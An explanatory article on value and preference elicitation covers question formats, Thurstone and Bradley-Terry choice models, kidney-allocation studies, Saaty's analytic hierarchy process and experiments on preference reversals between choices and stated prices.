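# How question format and human cognitive limits shape elicited values

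## What does it mean to elicit someone's values?

Value elicitation means asking people questions to learn what they value and how much. Health agencies use it to weigh a drug's benefits against its risks, economists use it to put a monetary value on environmental damage, and AI companies use it to train chatbots. In each case, somebody turns the answers into numbers that inform a decision.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) described pairs of fictional patients to people online and asked which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. In one pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, has waited 5 years for it, has one elderly dependent, could work 20 hours a week after the operation and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has waited 3, has no elderly dependents, could work 40 hours a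 week and is obese.

Respondents chose A in 53% of their answers and the other option in 47%. These percentages pool every answer from 52 people, who saw this pair up to twice in each of ten sessions. A split that close could come from two groups of nearly equal size with firm preferences, or from people who would each have answered differently on another day.

### Value, preference, utility and trade-off

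A value is something a person considers worth having, protecting or respecting, such as a long life or fairness to people who have queued. People hold many values, and several of them conflict in the kidney question.

A preference is narrower than a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and ranks one thing against another. "Long life is good" expresses a value, while "B should have the kidney rather than A" expresses a preference. The entry also separates partial preferences, which concern a single aspect, from a total preference, which takes everything into account. Years gained favour patient B, but time waited favours A, and for most people the elderly dependent would too. A respondent has to combine these partial preferences into a total one, and people often do so by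 intuition, with no reliable way to keep their decisions consistent.

People still disagree about what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to the mind, so that whoever picks A prefers A. Most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). On Samuelson's definition, everyone who answers the kidney question has a preference about it, but if a preference is a judgement, a person can click on A without having one.

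Utility is a number that represents how an option stands in a person's preferences. The word meant an amount of pleasure until Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure such amounts accurately and that social scientists should confine themselves to order. Ordinal utility represents only order. If someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ordering, and so do 300, 2 and 1. For a finite list of options, such numbers exist whenever the person can compare every pair (ties allowed) and the preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

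Averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless because the numbers only rank the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two even gambles, one between options numbered 2 and 4, the other between options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But replacing the 5 with a 10 preserves the ranking and raises the second average to 5, which makes the second gamble look better.

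Cardinal utility adds distances. The usual way to obtain it goes back to Frank Ramsey, and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and it uses lotteries. The researcher offers a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and asks what chance of Cardiff would make it exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. Say the answer is three in four. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, and if the person values a lottery at the average of its prizes weighted by their chances, then

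u(Bangkok) = ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾.

The end points are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok scores 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. For the same reason, the scale does not allow comparisons between people. Two travellers can both put Bangkok at ¾ even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Averaging the utilities of many respondents therefore requires a further assumption about how their scales compare.

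A trade-off means giving up some of one good thing to get more of another. For patients A and B, it might be how many extra years of life would outweigh two more years on the waiting list. *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies* describes patients' preferences as which features of a treatment matter to them, how much, and how they trade one off against another. A single choice between A and B reveals very little of this, because five features differ at once and someone who picks B may have done so because of the years of life or the working hours. Researchers therefore show many pairs (60 a session in the kidney study) and infer the weight of each feature from the pattern of choices. This requires a choice model, a formula for how likely a person is to choose each option given an assumed set of values. Boerstler's team used the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between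 two options' scores determines the odds of choosing one over the other.

### The same question in seven formats

Format means the form of the question and of the permitted answer. The kidney study used a pairwise comparison, but a researcher could have posed much the same dilemma in other formats.

| Format | The kidney question in that format | What the answer records |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | "From 0 to 10, how strong is patient A's claim to a kidney?" Then the same for B. | A level for each patient separately |
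| Ranking | "Put patients A, B, C and D in the order in which they should receive a kidney." | An order without distances |
| Pairwise comparison | "There is one kidney. Should A or B receive it?" | Which of the two comes first |
| Best-and-worst choice | "Which of these five facts about patient A counts most in favour of a transplant, and which counts least?" | The two ends of a list, with the middle left unsorted |
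| Price | "What is the most extra tax you would pay for a scheme that found a second kidney?" | A sum of money |
| Budget of votes | "Divide 100 points among years gained, time waited, dependents, working hours and weight." | Shares of a fixed total |
| Open conversation | "How should a hospital decide between patients like these?" | Reasons, in the person's own words |

There are many more variants. *Methods for exploring and eliciting patient preferences in the medical product lifecycle* (Soekhai, Whichello and colleagues, 2019) lists 32 methods in medicine alone, 10 that collect descriptions and 22 that collect numbers. It groups the numerical methods by what people are asked to do: choose between options, rank them, rate them, or compare two options as one feature is varied until they no longer prefer either.

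A rating does not require people to make a trade-off. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, give the example of a job seeker who rates the importance of salary 9 out of 10 and holidays 5, without ever saying how much salary a week of holiday is worth. Similarly, a respondent could give both kidney patients a 9, which would not help a hospital with one kidney choose between them. A pairwise comparison does make people choose, but it records only relative judgments, so someone could answer "A over B" whether they think both claims are strong or both are weak. Its usefulness also depends on which options are paired. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that a comparison may turn out to be between the two worst candidates, which wastes effort when the goal is to find the best.

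Best-and-worst questions come in three kinds, depending on whether the list holds features in general, the features of one particular case (as in the table), or three or more complete cases.

Stating a price is one example of what *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) calls a valuation task, in which a person states the amount that makes two options equally good. In another of its examples, a person states the guaranteed sum that is worth as much as a 60% chance of 30. A researcher can ask for the amount directly or present a list of choices in which only that amount changes from row to row. Health researchers also use years of life or numbers of people instead of money. For the kidney patients, the natural question would be "How many years would A have to gain for the two claims to be equal?" The answer states the trade-off directly. Money fits this case badly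 because the tax question in the table is about a new scheme, not the choice between A and B.

With a budget of votes, respondents can give more votes to waiting time only by giving fewer to something else, so nobody can call everything important. Open conversation covers interviews, focus groups and citizens' juries, in which a group discusses an issue using evidence. It produces no score, but it is the only format in the table that lets respondents object to the question, for instance by replying that a patient's weight should not be considered.

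### Who asks, and what for

Environmental economists wanted to put prices on things that aren't sold in markets. Assessing environmental damage requires a sum of money, and researchers using contingent valuation surveys get one by asking people what they would pay to have or keep something. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, accept the need for such sums and accept basing them on what people say they prefer, but they object that coming up with a single overall price demands more thought than respondents can realistically give.

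In health, Whichello, Levitan and colleagues (2020) report in *Appraising patient preference methods for decision-making in the medical product lifecycle* that the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency have both published guidance on studies of patients' preferences. The results can inform judgements about whether a treatment's benefits justify its risks. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) describes how the US transplant network invited its community to compare all 28 pairs of eight considerations for distributing kidneys, including waiting time and survival after the transplant. For each pair, participants marked how much more one consideration should count, from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). The organisers combined the marks into weights for a committee designing a new points system. Of the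 431 participants, 65% worked in transplant hospitals and about 1% belonged to the general public or other groups, so Larkin warns the committee not to read the overall ratings as a public opinion survey.

Opinion researchers use similar questions on representative policy choices, where asking only "do you support this?" would hide the trade-offs. *Population preferences for non-pharmaceutical interventions to control the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* studied how people weighed public health against individual rights and the economy. It combined best-and-worst questions with a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between packages of features. In participatory budgeting, where residents help decide how to spend public money, the ballot is the question format. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) lists several ballot designs, including knapsack voting, in which each voter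 picks projects that fit within the budget, and cumulative voting, in which each voter spreads points over the projects.

The kidney study comes from AI research, where developers want automated systems to follow the moral views of the people they affect. Pairwise comparisons are the usual tool there because people find them intuitive. Developers also use these comparisons, on a far larger scale, to train language models. A language model is a program that writes text, having learned from a vast body of writing which words tend to follow which. To steer it, developers show people two of its answers to the same request and ask which is better. They train a second program, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the language model until the reward model scores its answers highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

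Some question formats measure how strongly people prefer one option to another, as well as which one they prefer. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asked people to rank a language model's answers and to state how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one.

### Where error can enter

Pommeranz and colleagues describe three components in turning a person's values into a number in a computer: what the person has in mind, the elicitation, and the representation in the system that uses the answers. Any one of these can fail even if the other two work.

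A person may have no settled value to report. Many people have never considered who should get a scarce kidney, but they will still choose A or B in a survey. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish non-attitudes, which are answers with no view behind them, from constructed preferences, which people form while answering from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference carries some information about what the person cares about. Researchers disagree about how many preferences are constructed. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asked in what sense preferences exist at all if equivalent questions produce different rankings of the same options.

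A question can also distort a view the person already has. Someone who thinks that the two patients have equal claims and should draw lots cannot report this in a forced choice, a comparison that allows no tie, no "cannot decide" and no refusal. Words can also mean different things to different readers. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", a standard criterion for judging chatbots, which one person may understand as informative and another as emotionally supportive. In the kidney question, one respondent might take hours of work after the operation as a sign of good health, and another as a sign of usefulness to society. Asking again would not expose the problem, since a respondent who always reads the phrase the same way will keep giving the same answer.

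The remaining possibility is that the answer is sincere and clear, but the model represents it incorrectly. Suppose a respondent gives the kidney to whoever has waited longest and looks at other facts only to break a tie. (Boerstler's team programmed such a rule as a benchmark of perfect consistency.) This respondent picks A every time. A model that adds up weighted features will correctly give waiting time a large weight. But if it also gives any weight to years of life, it will falsely imply that enough extra years would change the choice to B. This mismatch between the model and how people actually produce their answers is called misspecification.

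Missing views, distorting questions and misspecified models call for very different repairs. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that AI developers have worked hard on better ways to combine answers but have neglected whether those answers are preferences at all. If people held no view, neither a better formula nor better wording can recover one. If the question distorted their answers, researchers have to replace it and ask people again. If the model was misspecified, the answers may still be good, and an analyst can reanalyze the same data with a better model.

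## How are choices between pairs turned into a scale of values?

A single comparison shows which option a person picked, but not how far apart the two options are. A large set of comparisons can indicate that distance, because answers split more evenly when two options are close. If 95% of answers favour A over B and 55% favour B over C, then A is probably well ahead of B, and B only slightly ahead of C. The usual choice models use a formula to convert these shares of answers into distances.

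### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the first such formula in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He had in mind tasks like judging which of two weights is heavier or which of two handwriting samples is better. He proposed that each object produces a reaction somewhere on an inner scale, that this reaction varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever object produced the stronger reaction. The same object nearly always wins when the two lie far apart on the scale, but the choice often flips when they are close enough for their reactions to overlap.

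Thurstone assumed that the reactions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The law in full is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2r₁₂σ₁σ₂).

Here S₁ and S₂ are the typical positions of the two objects, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much reactions to each object vary, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two reactions within one judgment. The term x₁₂ is the share of judgments in favour of object 1, converted into standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 0.61 and 95% becomes about 1.64.

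Researchers can count the shares, but the other quantities are hard to estimate, so they tend to use a simplification Thurstone called Case V. It gives every object the same spread, which makes the distance proportional to x₁₂. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone later compared Case V with Case III, which lets the spreads differ, and offered a criterion for choosing between them.

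Thurstone soon applied the method to more than weights and handwriting. *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* measured how serious people considered various crimes, and he admitted that this required compromises "that the psychophysicist would not tolerate". In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* he applied Case V to a group in which each person gave only one judgment. The formula turns a 73% share into the same distance whether it comes from one person's repeated answers or from a group. But one person's 73% reflects wavering, while a group's may, like the near-even split over the two kidney patients, reflect firm disagreement.

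### The Bradley-Terry model and Luce's axiom

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry introduced the model that bears their names. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had documented it in 1928, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), and they rediscovered it independently. Each option has a positive strength p, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of the combined strength:

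P(A over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

It is often handier to work with the logarithm of the strength, s = ln p, which is usually what people mean by a score. The formula then becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)),

so only the gap between the scores matters. Suppose A beats B in 73% of answers. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so A's score is 1 higher than B's. If B also beats C 73% of the time, the gap from A to C is 2. The model therefore predicts that A will beat C with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), or 88%, before anyone has compared the two.

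If people then compare A and C directly and only 60% choose A, that share corresponds to a gap of 0.4, while the other two comparisons imply a gap of 2. Chance could explain the difference if each pair got a handful of answers, but not if each got hundreds. In that case, it is more likely that no single set of scores describes the answers. Respondents may have judged A against C by a different consideration, or the pool may contain groups with different values. Standard software will still return scores. With equal numbers of answers per pair, the best fit puts neighboring options about 0.46 apart and predicts 61%, 61% and 72% where people gave 73%, 73% and 60%. Each prediction is off by about 12 points, and the error can't be seen from the scores alone. The options are still ranked A, B, C, so the error matters only to someone who uses the distances between them.

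Thurstone's Case V gives almost the same results as Bradley-Terry. In the first example, it predicts 89% for A over C, where Bradley-Terry predicts 88%. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, place both in a family of models where the probability of choosing an option is an S-shaped function of the score gap. The two curves can both come from random error. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, describe a person who has a fixed score for each option, adds a random error to each and picks the higher total. The errors stand for things like mood or a lapse of attention. Normally distributed errors give Thurstone's curve, and errors from the Gumbel distribution, which has a slightly different shape, give the Bradley-Terry curve.

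The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without assuming anything about errors. He started from a condition that economists call independence from irrelevant alternatives. *Normalization of Consumer Valuations* states it as the requirement that the relative probability of choosing either of two options should not depend on which others are available. In the example above, A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and therefore strengths of about 7.4, 2.7 and 1. If someone may choose among all three, Luce's rule gives A 67% of the choices, B 24% and C 9%. A is still chosen about 2.7 times as often as B, as it was when C was absent. People often violate this condition, but anyone who accepts it can use results from pairs to predict choices among more options.

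### From scores to weights

Scoring each option separately is no help with an option that nobody has judged. Researchers who want to know why people choose as they do therefore build each score from features:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is a fact about the option, such as years on the waiting list, and each w is the weight of that fact. The software looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

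Leaving aside working hours and body weight, patient A in the kidney study by Boerstler's team would gain 10 fewer years of life than patient B, but has waited 2 years longer and has a dependent. With invented weights of 0.08 per year of life gained, 0.2 per year waited and 0.5 per dependent, A's score minus B's is −0.8 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, and the model predicts that A will get the kidney in about 52% of answers. Under these weights, one year of waiting counts as much as 0.2/0.08 = 2.5 years of life, so five extra years of life would offset two more years on the list.

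Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) built the method into a working algorithm in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Software finds the swaps, and often several sets of swaps would save the same number of people. The team wanted to use public judgments to break these ties.

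The researchers first asked 100 people online which facts about a patient should count, and kept the three most common kinds of answer. They used these to create eight imaginary patients, who were aged 30 or 70, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs, and the researchers used the 8,092 answers to estimate one Bradley-Terry strength for each patient. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank had a strength of 1. Skin cancer in remission alone lowered this to 0.236, heavy drinking alone to 0.103, and being 70 alone to 0.070. The 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission had a strength of 0.003.

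If the features added up on the score scale, their effects on strength would multiply, and a 30-year-old with both problems would have a strength of 0.236 × 0.103 = 0.024. The strength estimated directly from people's choices was 0.036, so the two problems together lowered the score by somewhat less than the sum of their separate effects.

Freedman and colleagues warn against reading the strengths as moral worth. A ratio of 1 to 0.236 means that about 81% of respondents would pick the first patient, not that saving that patient is four times as important. The team therefore never used the strengths to choose between, say, two patients of one type and three of another. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the solution of that size with the highest total strength.

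In simulations of five years of matching, the new algorithm and the standard one both found a kidney for about 62% of patients, but the new one matched the top-ranked type of patient nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked type. Almost all of the change affected patient-donor pairs with hard-to-match blood types. The results barely changed when the team replaced the strengths with nearly equal numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), so tie-breaking depended almost entirely on the ranking of patient types rather than the distances between them.

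Pooling has a drawback that the simulations do not show. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, objects that an algorithm with one strength per patient type will always favour the healthy light drinker over the healthy heavy drinker, although some respondents chose the other way. The model implies that they make up about 9% of the total, yet their view never affects how a tie is broken. Her alternative estimates how the weights vary across the population and draws a new set for each patient-donor pair that enters the exchange. In simulation, this improved the average rank of donations in the sampled rankings without reducing the number of transplants.

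### What the formula assumes

Besides independence from irrelevant alternatives, these numbers depend on the assumption that each option has a single score, which stays the same whatever the option is paired with. When answers from different people are pooled, the model also uses the same score for everyone.

Because scores are points on a line, the model also requires preferences to be transitive. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can reproduce the pattern. People do sometimes give circular answers, and the model has to treat all of them as error.

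Finally, the chance of an "error" is assumed to depend only on the score gap, which is often implausible. If two kidney patients are identical except that one would gain an extra month of life, nearly everyone will choose that patient, because the other has no offsetting advantage. Under the model, this near-unanimity implies a huge score gap, although a month may matter very little to the respondents. Respondents may also split evenly between two patients who differ in every respect, simply because the two are hard to compare. The full version of Thurstone's law can account for such differences through its separate spreads and its correlation term. Case V and Bradley-Terry give up this flexibility so that there are fewer quantities to estimate.

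### How many questions does it take?

A set of n options contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so asking about all of them soon becomes impractical as n grows. A full ranking needs far fewer questions if each question depends on the earlier answers, as in computer sorting methods. To place a new option in a ranked list of 50, a person can compare it with the middle option, then with the middle option of the half it belongs in, and so on. This takes about six questions instead of 50. Ranking n options this way takes roughly n log₂ n questions.

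| Options | Questions for all pairs | Questions for a ranking by sorting (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 24 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 282 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 664 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 9,966 |

Sorting needs fewer comparisons than asking about every pair only because it assumes that preferences are transitive. Someone who has put A above B and B above C is never asked to choose between A and C, so a preference for C over A would go undetected. One careless answer near the start can also leave an option permanently in the wrong half of the list.

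When the pairs are fixed in advance, the choice of pairs affects how accurate the scores are. Shah and colleagues show that a chain (A against B, B against C and so on) is a poor design because errors build up along it. For d items and n answers, the worst-case squared error of the scores grows at least as fast as d³/n. The error grows only as fast as d²/n if the answers are spread evenly over all pairs, or if every item is compared with one common item.

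Surveys of the public can rarely ask anyone even 282 questions. In *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons*, Ebadian, Halpern and Micha work out what a group loses when each member answers only t comparisons among m options. They represent people and options as points in a space, where an option is worse for a person the further away it is. The best option has the smallest total distance from everyone. The loss, called distortion, is the chosen option's total distance divided by the best option's, in the worst case consistent with the answers. They prove that distortion grows at least in proportion to m/t, however the questions are chosen and the answers combined.

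A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose 100 people each answer 10 comparisons among 100 options. Each of the 1,000 answers involves two options, so an option appears in 20 answers on average. At least one option, X, must appear in at most 20 answers, which means at least 80 people have said nothing about it. If the method selects X, those 80 may hate it. Suppose their dissatisfaction is 2 each with X and 0 with every other option, while the remaining 20 people have a dissatisfaction of 1 each with every option. Total dissatisfaction is then 180 with X, nine times the 20 it would be with any other option. If the method selects another option, the 80 may instead love X. Swapping their scores gives a total of 180 for the selected option and 20 for X.

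Ebadian and colleagues also give a method that keeps the loss proportional to m/t while visiting each person only once, but it has to adapt its questions to earlier answers. If the researcher fixes every question in advance, as in an ordinary printed survey, the worst-case loss grows as m²/t, which is far worse when there are many options. Both results describe the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller. The proof also assumes that nothing is known about X. If the features in a weighted-feature model capture what people care about, the model can sometimes do better, because answers about other options give information about X.

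### Asking "how many times better?"

Another way to ask fewer questions is to get more information from each answer. The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process in the 1970s for decisions with several criteria. A person compares the criteria in pairs, then compares the options in pairs under each criterion. For each pair, they state how many times more important or better one item is, using the same 1 to 9 scale as in the US transplant network's exercise. Saaty's method can produce weights from a single respondent because it uses these stated ratios, whereas Bradley-Terry infers strength from how often people choose an option.

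For three items, say the person answers that A is 3 times B, that B is 3 times C, and that A is 2 times C. The answers and their reciprocals fill a table:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

The first two answers imply that A is 9 times C, so the third contradicts them. Saaty's method finds the weights that best reconcile the answers (the principal eigenvector of the table). Here the weights are about 0.54 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.16 for C. They make A 1.8 times B and 3.3 times C, and they match none of the person's answers.

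The principal eigenvalue λ measures the size of the conflict. It equals the number of items, n, when the answers agree perfectly, and rises above n when they do not. For three items, λ = 1 + k + 1/k, where k is the cube root of 3 × 3 ÷ 2, or about 1.65, so λ ≈ 3.26. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1) = 0.26/2 = 0.13. Saaty divided this by the average index of tables filled in at random, which is 0.58 for three items, to get a consistency ratio of about 0.22. His usual limit is 0.1, so an analyst would ask this person to reconsider. The test is fairly lenient. If the person had rated A at 4 times C, still less than half of the implied 9, the ratio would have been 0.06 and the table would have passed.

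The best-known objection concerns rank reversal. In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear described a decision with three equally important criteria, in which option B beat option A by 0.47 to 0.45. They then added a fourth option, an exact copy of B. Nothing about A or B had changed, yet A now led by 0.37 to 0.29. This happened because the original method divides a fixed total among the options under each criterion, so the copy took a large share where B was strong and little where A was strong.

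Saaty replied that a copy can be a good reason to change one's mind. A shopper who slightly prefers one hat may choose another after seeing that the shop has many of the first. He also offered a variant, the ideal mode, which divides each score by the best option's score under that criterion instead of by the total. Adding a copy then changes nothing, although a new option that becomes the best under some criterion can still reverse the order of the others. The hat example shows that some reversals are reasonable, but it does not justify the original arithmetic, which reverses the order even for people who don't care about rarity. If A and B were kidney patients, the arrival of a second patient just like B would be a strange reason to move A ahead.

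### Why compare at all, when people could give scores?

The main argument for asking people to compare pairs is that they don't need a shared scale. One person's 7 may be another's 9, and the same person may grade more harshly on some occasions than others, but "A is better than B" means the same thing from either person. On the other hand, a score from 0 to 100 seems to contain more information than a choice between two options. Anyone with scores can also turn them into comparisons by checking which is higher, so scoring seems to be at least as good as comparing.

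Shah and colleagues tested that reasoning in seven experiments with 100 online workers each, assigning every worker at random to score items or to compare them. They then converted the scores into comparisons. Where a correct answer existed, they counted mistakes:

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
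| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |

Comparing was also faster in every experiment. People evidently do not compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting.

The two remaining tasks had no correct answer, so the team measured how often workers disagreed. These tasks are the closest to value questions, and the advantage of comparing over scoring was less clear. For the relevance of search results, disagreement was 31% when comparing and 35% when scoring. For advertising slogans, it was 44% when comparing and 42% when scoring.

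Fewer errors per answer do not by themselves make comparisons the better format, because each comparison gives less information than a score. When the team estimated actual quantities from five workers at a time, comparisons gave the smaller squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and for piano notes. Scores did very slightly better for spelling mistakes, where the two formats had been almost equally noisy. In the team's theory, the error shrinks at the same rate in both formats as answers accumulate, so which format is more accurate depends on how noisy each one is. An earlier version of the work, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), therefore advises trying both formats first on a few items with known answers. Values have no known correct answers, so researchers who study them have to rely on agreement between people or over time.

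In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how closely experts agreed when judging paintings. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, first rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared the same paintings in pairs. Agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 when the rankings came from comparisons and 0.697 when they came from ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

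The experts used the five-point rating scale differently. One expert's average was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of extreme scores, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another, even though all had studied reference paintings for each level. Familiarity may have helped the comparisons, since the experts had already seen every painting once, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A larger number of judgments is a less likely explanation, because the comparisons kept their advantage when the number was equalised.

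The improvement took much more time. The experts spent about 7 hours on the ratings and 108 on the comparisons, even though they judged only 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each genre. Comparisons are also only relative, so judging more pairs within a genre could not show whether its best painting is any good, or whether the best landscape is as good as the best flower painting. To establish that, the team went back to the ratings. They took the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on most closely, fixed those on the scale from 1 to 5, and used the comparisons to place the rest around them.

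## Does asking for a rating, a price or a choice change the answer?

In many experiments, people favour A over B when asked in one format (a rating, a price or a choice) and B over A when asked in another. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Differences in noise alone would not explain it, because formats that measured the same values would produce the same ranking once enough people had answered.

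### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known demonstration comes from two psychologists, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They made up pairs of bets like this one:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

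On average, the two bets pay almost the same. The safe bet is worth 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the long shot is worth 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. Yet when students had chosen the safe bet, they later put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

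Two more experiments changed the kind of price and the stakes. For each bet, the last two columns give the share of choices in its favor that people's prices then contradicted.

| People | Price | Stakes | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

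The 14 students in the last row got individual coaching and saw every pair and every bet three times. Before the final round, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. A roulette wheel then generated an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise, the student played the bet. Under this rule, students do best by stating exactly what the bet is worth to them, because a higher price only rules out sales they would have wanted.

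Indifference does not explain the reversals. In the first experiment, students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the safe bet, the average rating was about 3.1 whether or not their prices later contradicted the choice.

Carelessness does not explain them either. Suppose that students have one true ranking of each pair, which puts the safe bet first with probability p, and that they sometimes slip when choosing or pricing. Call the shares of the four possible results a (safe bet ahead in both tasks, 8.5% in the first experiment), b (safe bet chosen, long shot priced higher, 42.5%), c (the opposite reversal, 3.1%) and d (long shot ahead in both, 45.9%). Whatever the rates of slips, it follows that

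p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)].

Calculated from the data, the right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half. At that value of p, the two kinds of reversal should also be equally common, but one (b) was almost 14 times as common as the other (c).

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people process the bets differently in the two tasks. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and subtract too little for the risks, so the price stays too close to the starting number. This effect is called anchoring. A choice between two bets has no such starting number. In the first experiment, selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth, while those for the safe bets averaged 7 cents less.

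The second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. More people chose the safe bet when the long shot's potential loss was larger relative to the safe bet's (a correlation of 0.82), but potential losses had no such effect on prices. More people priced the long shot higher when its prize was larger relative to the safe bet's (0.55), but the relative size of the prize had almost no correlation with their choices (−0.03). Psychologists use the term compatibility to mean that a feature counts for more when its units match those of the answer, as dollars to win match a price in dollars.

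In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average. This suggests that the reversals don't occur just because students who rarely gamble are unusually easy to confuse.

### Economists try to make the effect go away

If people's choices and the prices they state do not come from a single ranking, no one utility function describes both, and an economist who infers utilities from one format will mispredict answers in the other. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott wrote that their experiments were "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 possible explanations for preference reversals, including weak incentives, indifference,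 confusion, and the fact that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, who have a reputation for deceiving their subjects.

The experimenters gave students six pairs of bets and let them answer "don't care" when choosing. One group received a flat fee. For the other, the experimenters picked one decision at random at the end and played it for real money, so any answer might count. Students who had chosen the safe bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time in the flat-fee group and 70% of the time in the group playing for money. In both groups, students who had chosen the long shot priced the safe bet higher only a little over 10% of the time.

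The incentives failed to remove these reversals, but the results don't show that money made people less consistent. Students playing for money chose the safe bet less often (99 times, against 127 in the flat-fee group), so their reversal percentage was calculated from a smaller base. The reversals made up about a quarter of all pairs in both groups. In a second experiment, Grether and Plott removed the language of buying and selling from the pricing task, in case students were haggling out of habit, and the reversals persisted.

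### The most important feature counts for more in a choice

Reversals also occur without gambling. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, told people that about 600 people a year died on Israel's roads and described two safety programmes. Programme X would reduce deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million a year, and programme Y would reduce them to 570 for $12 million.

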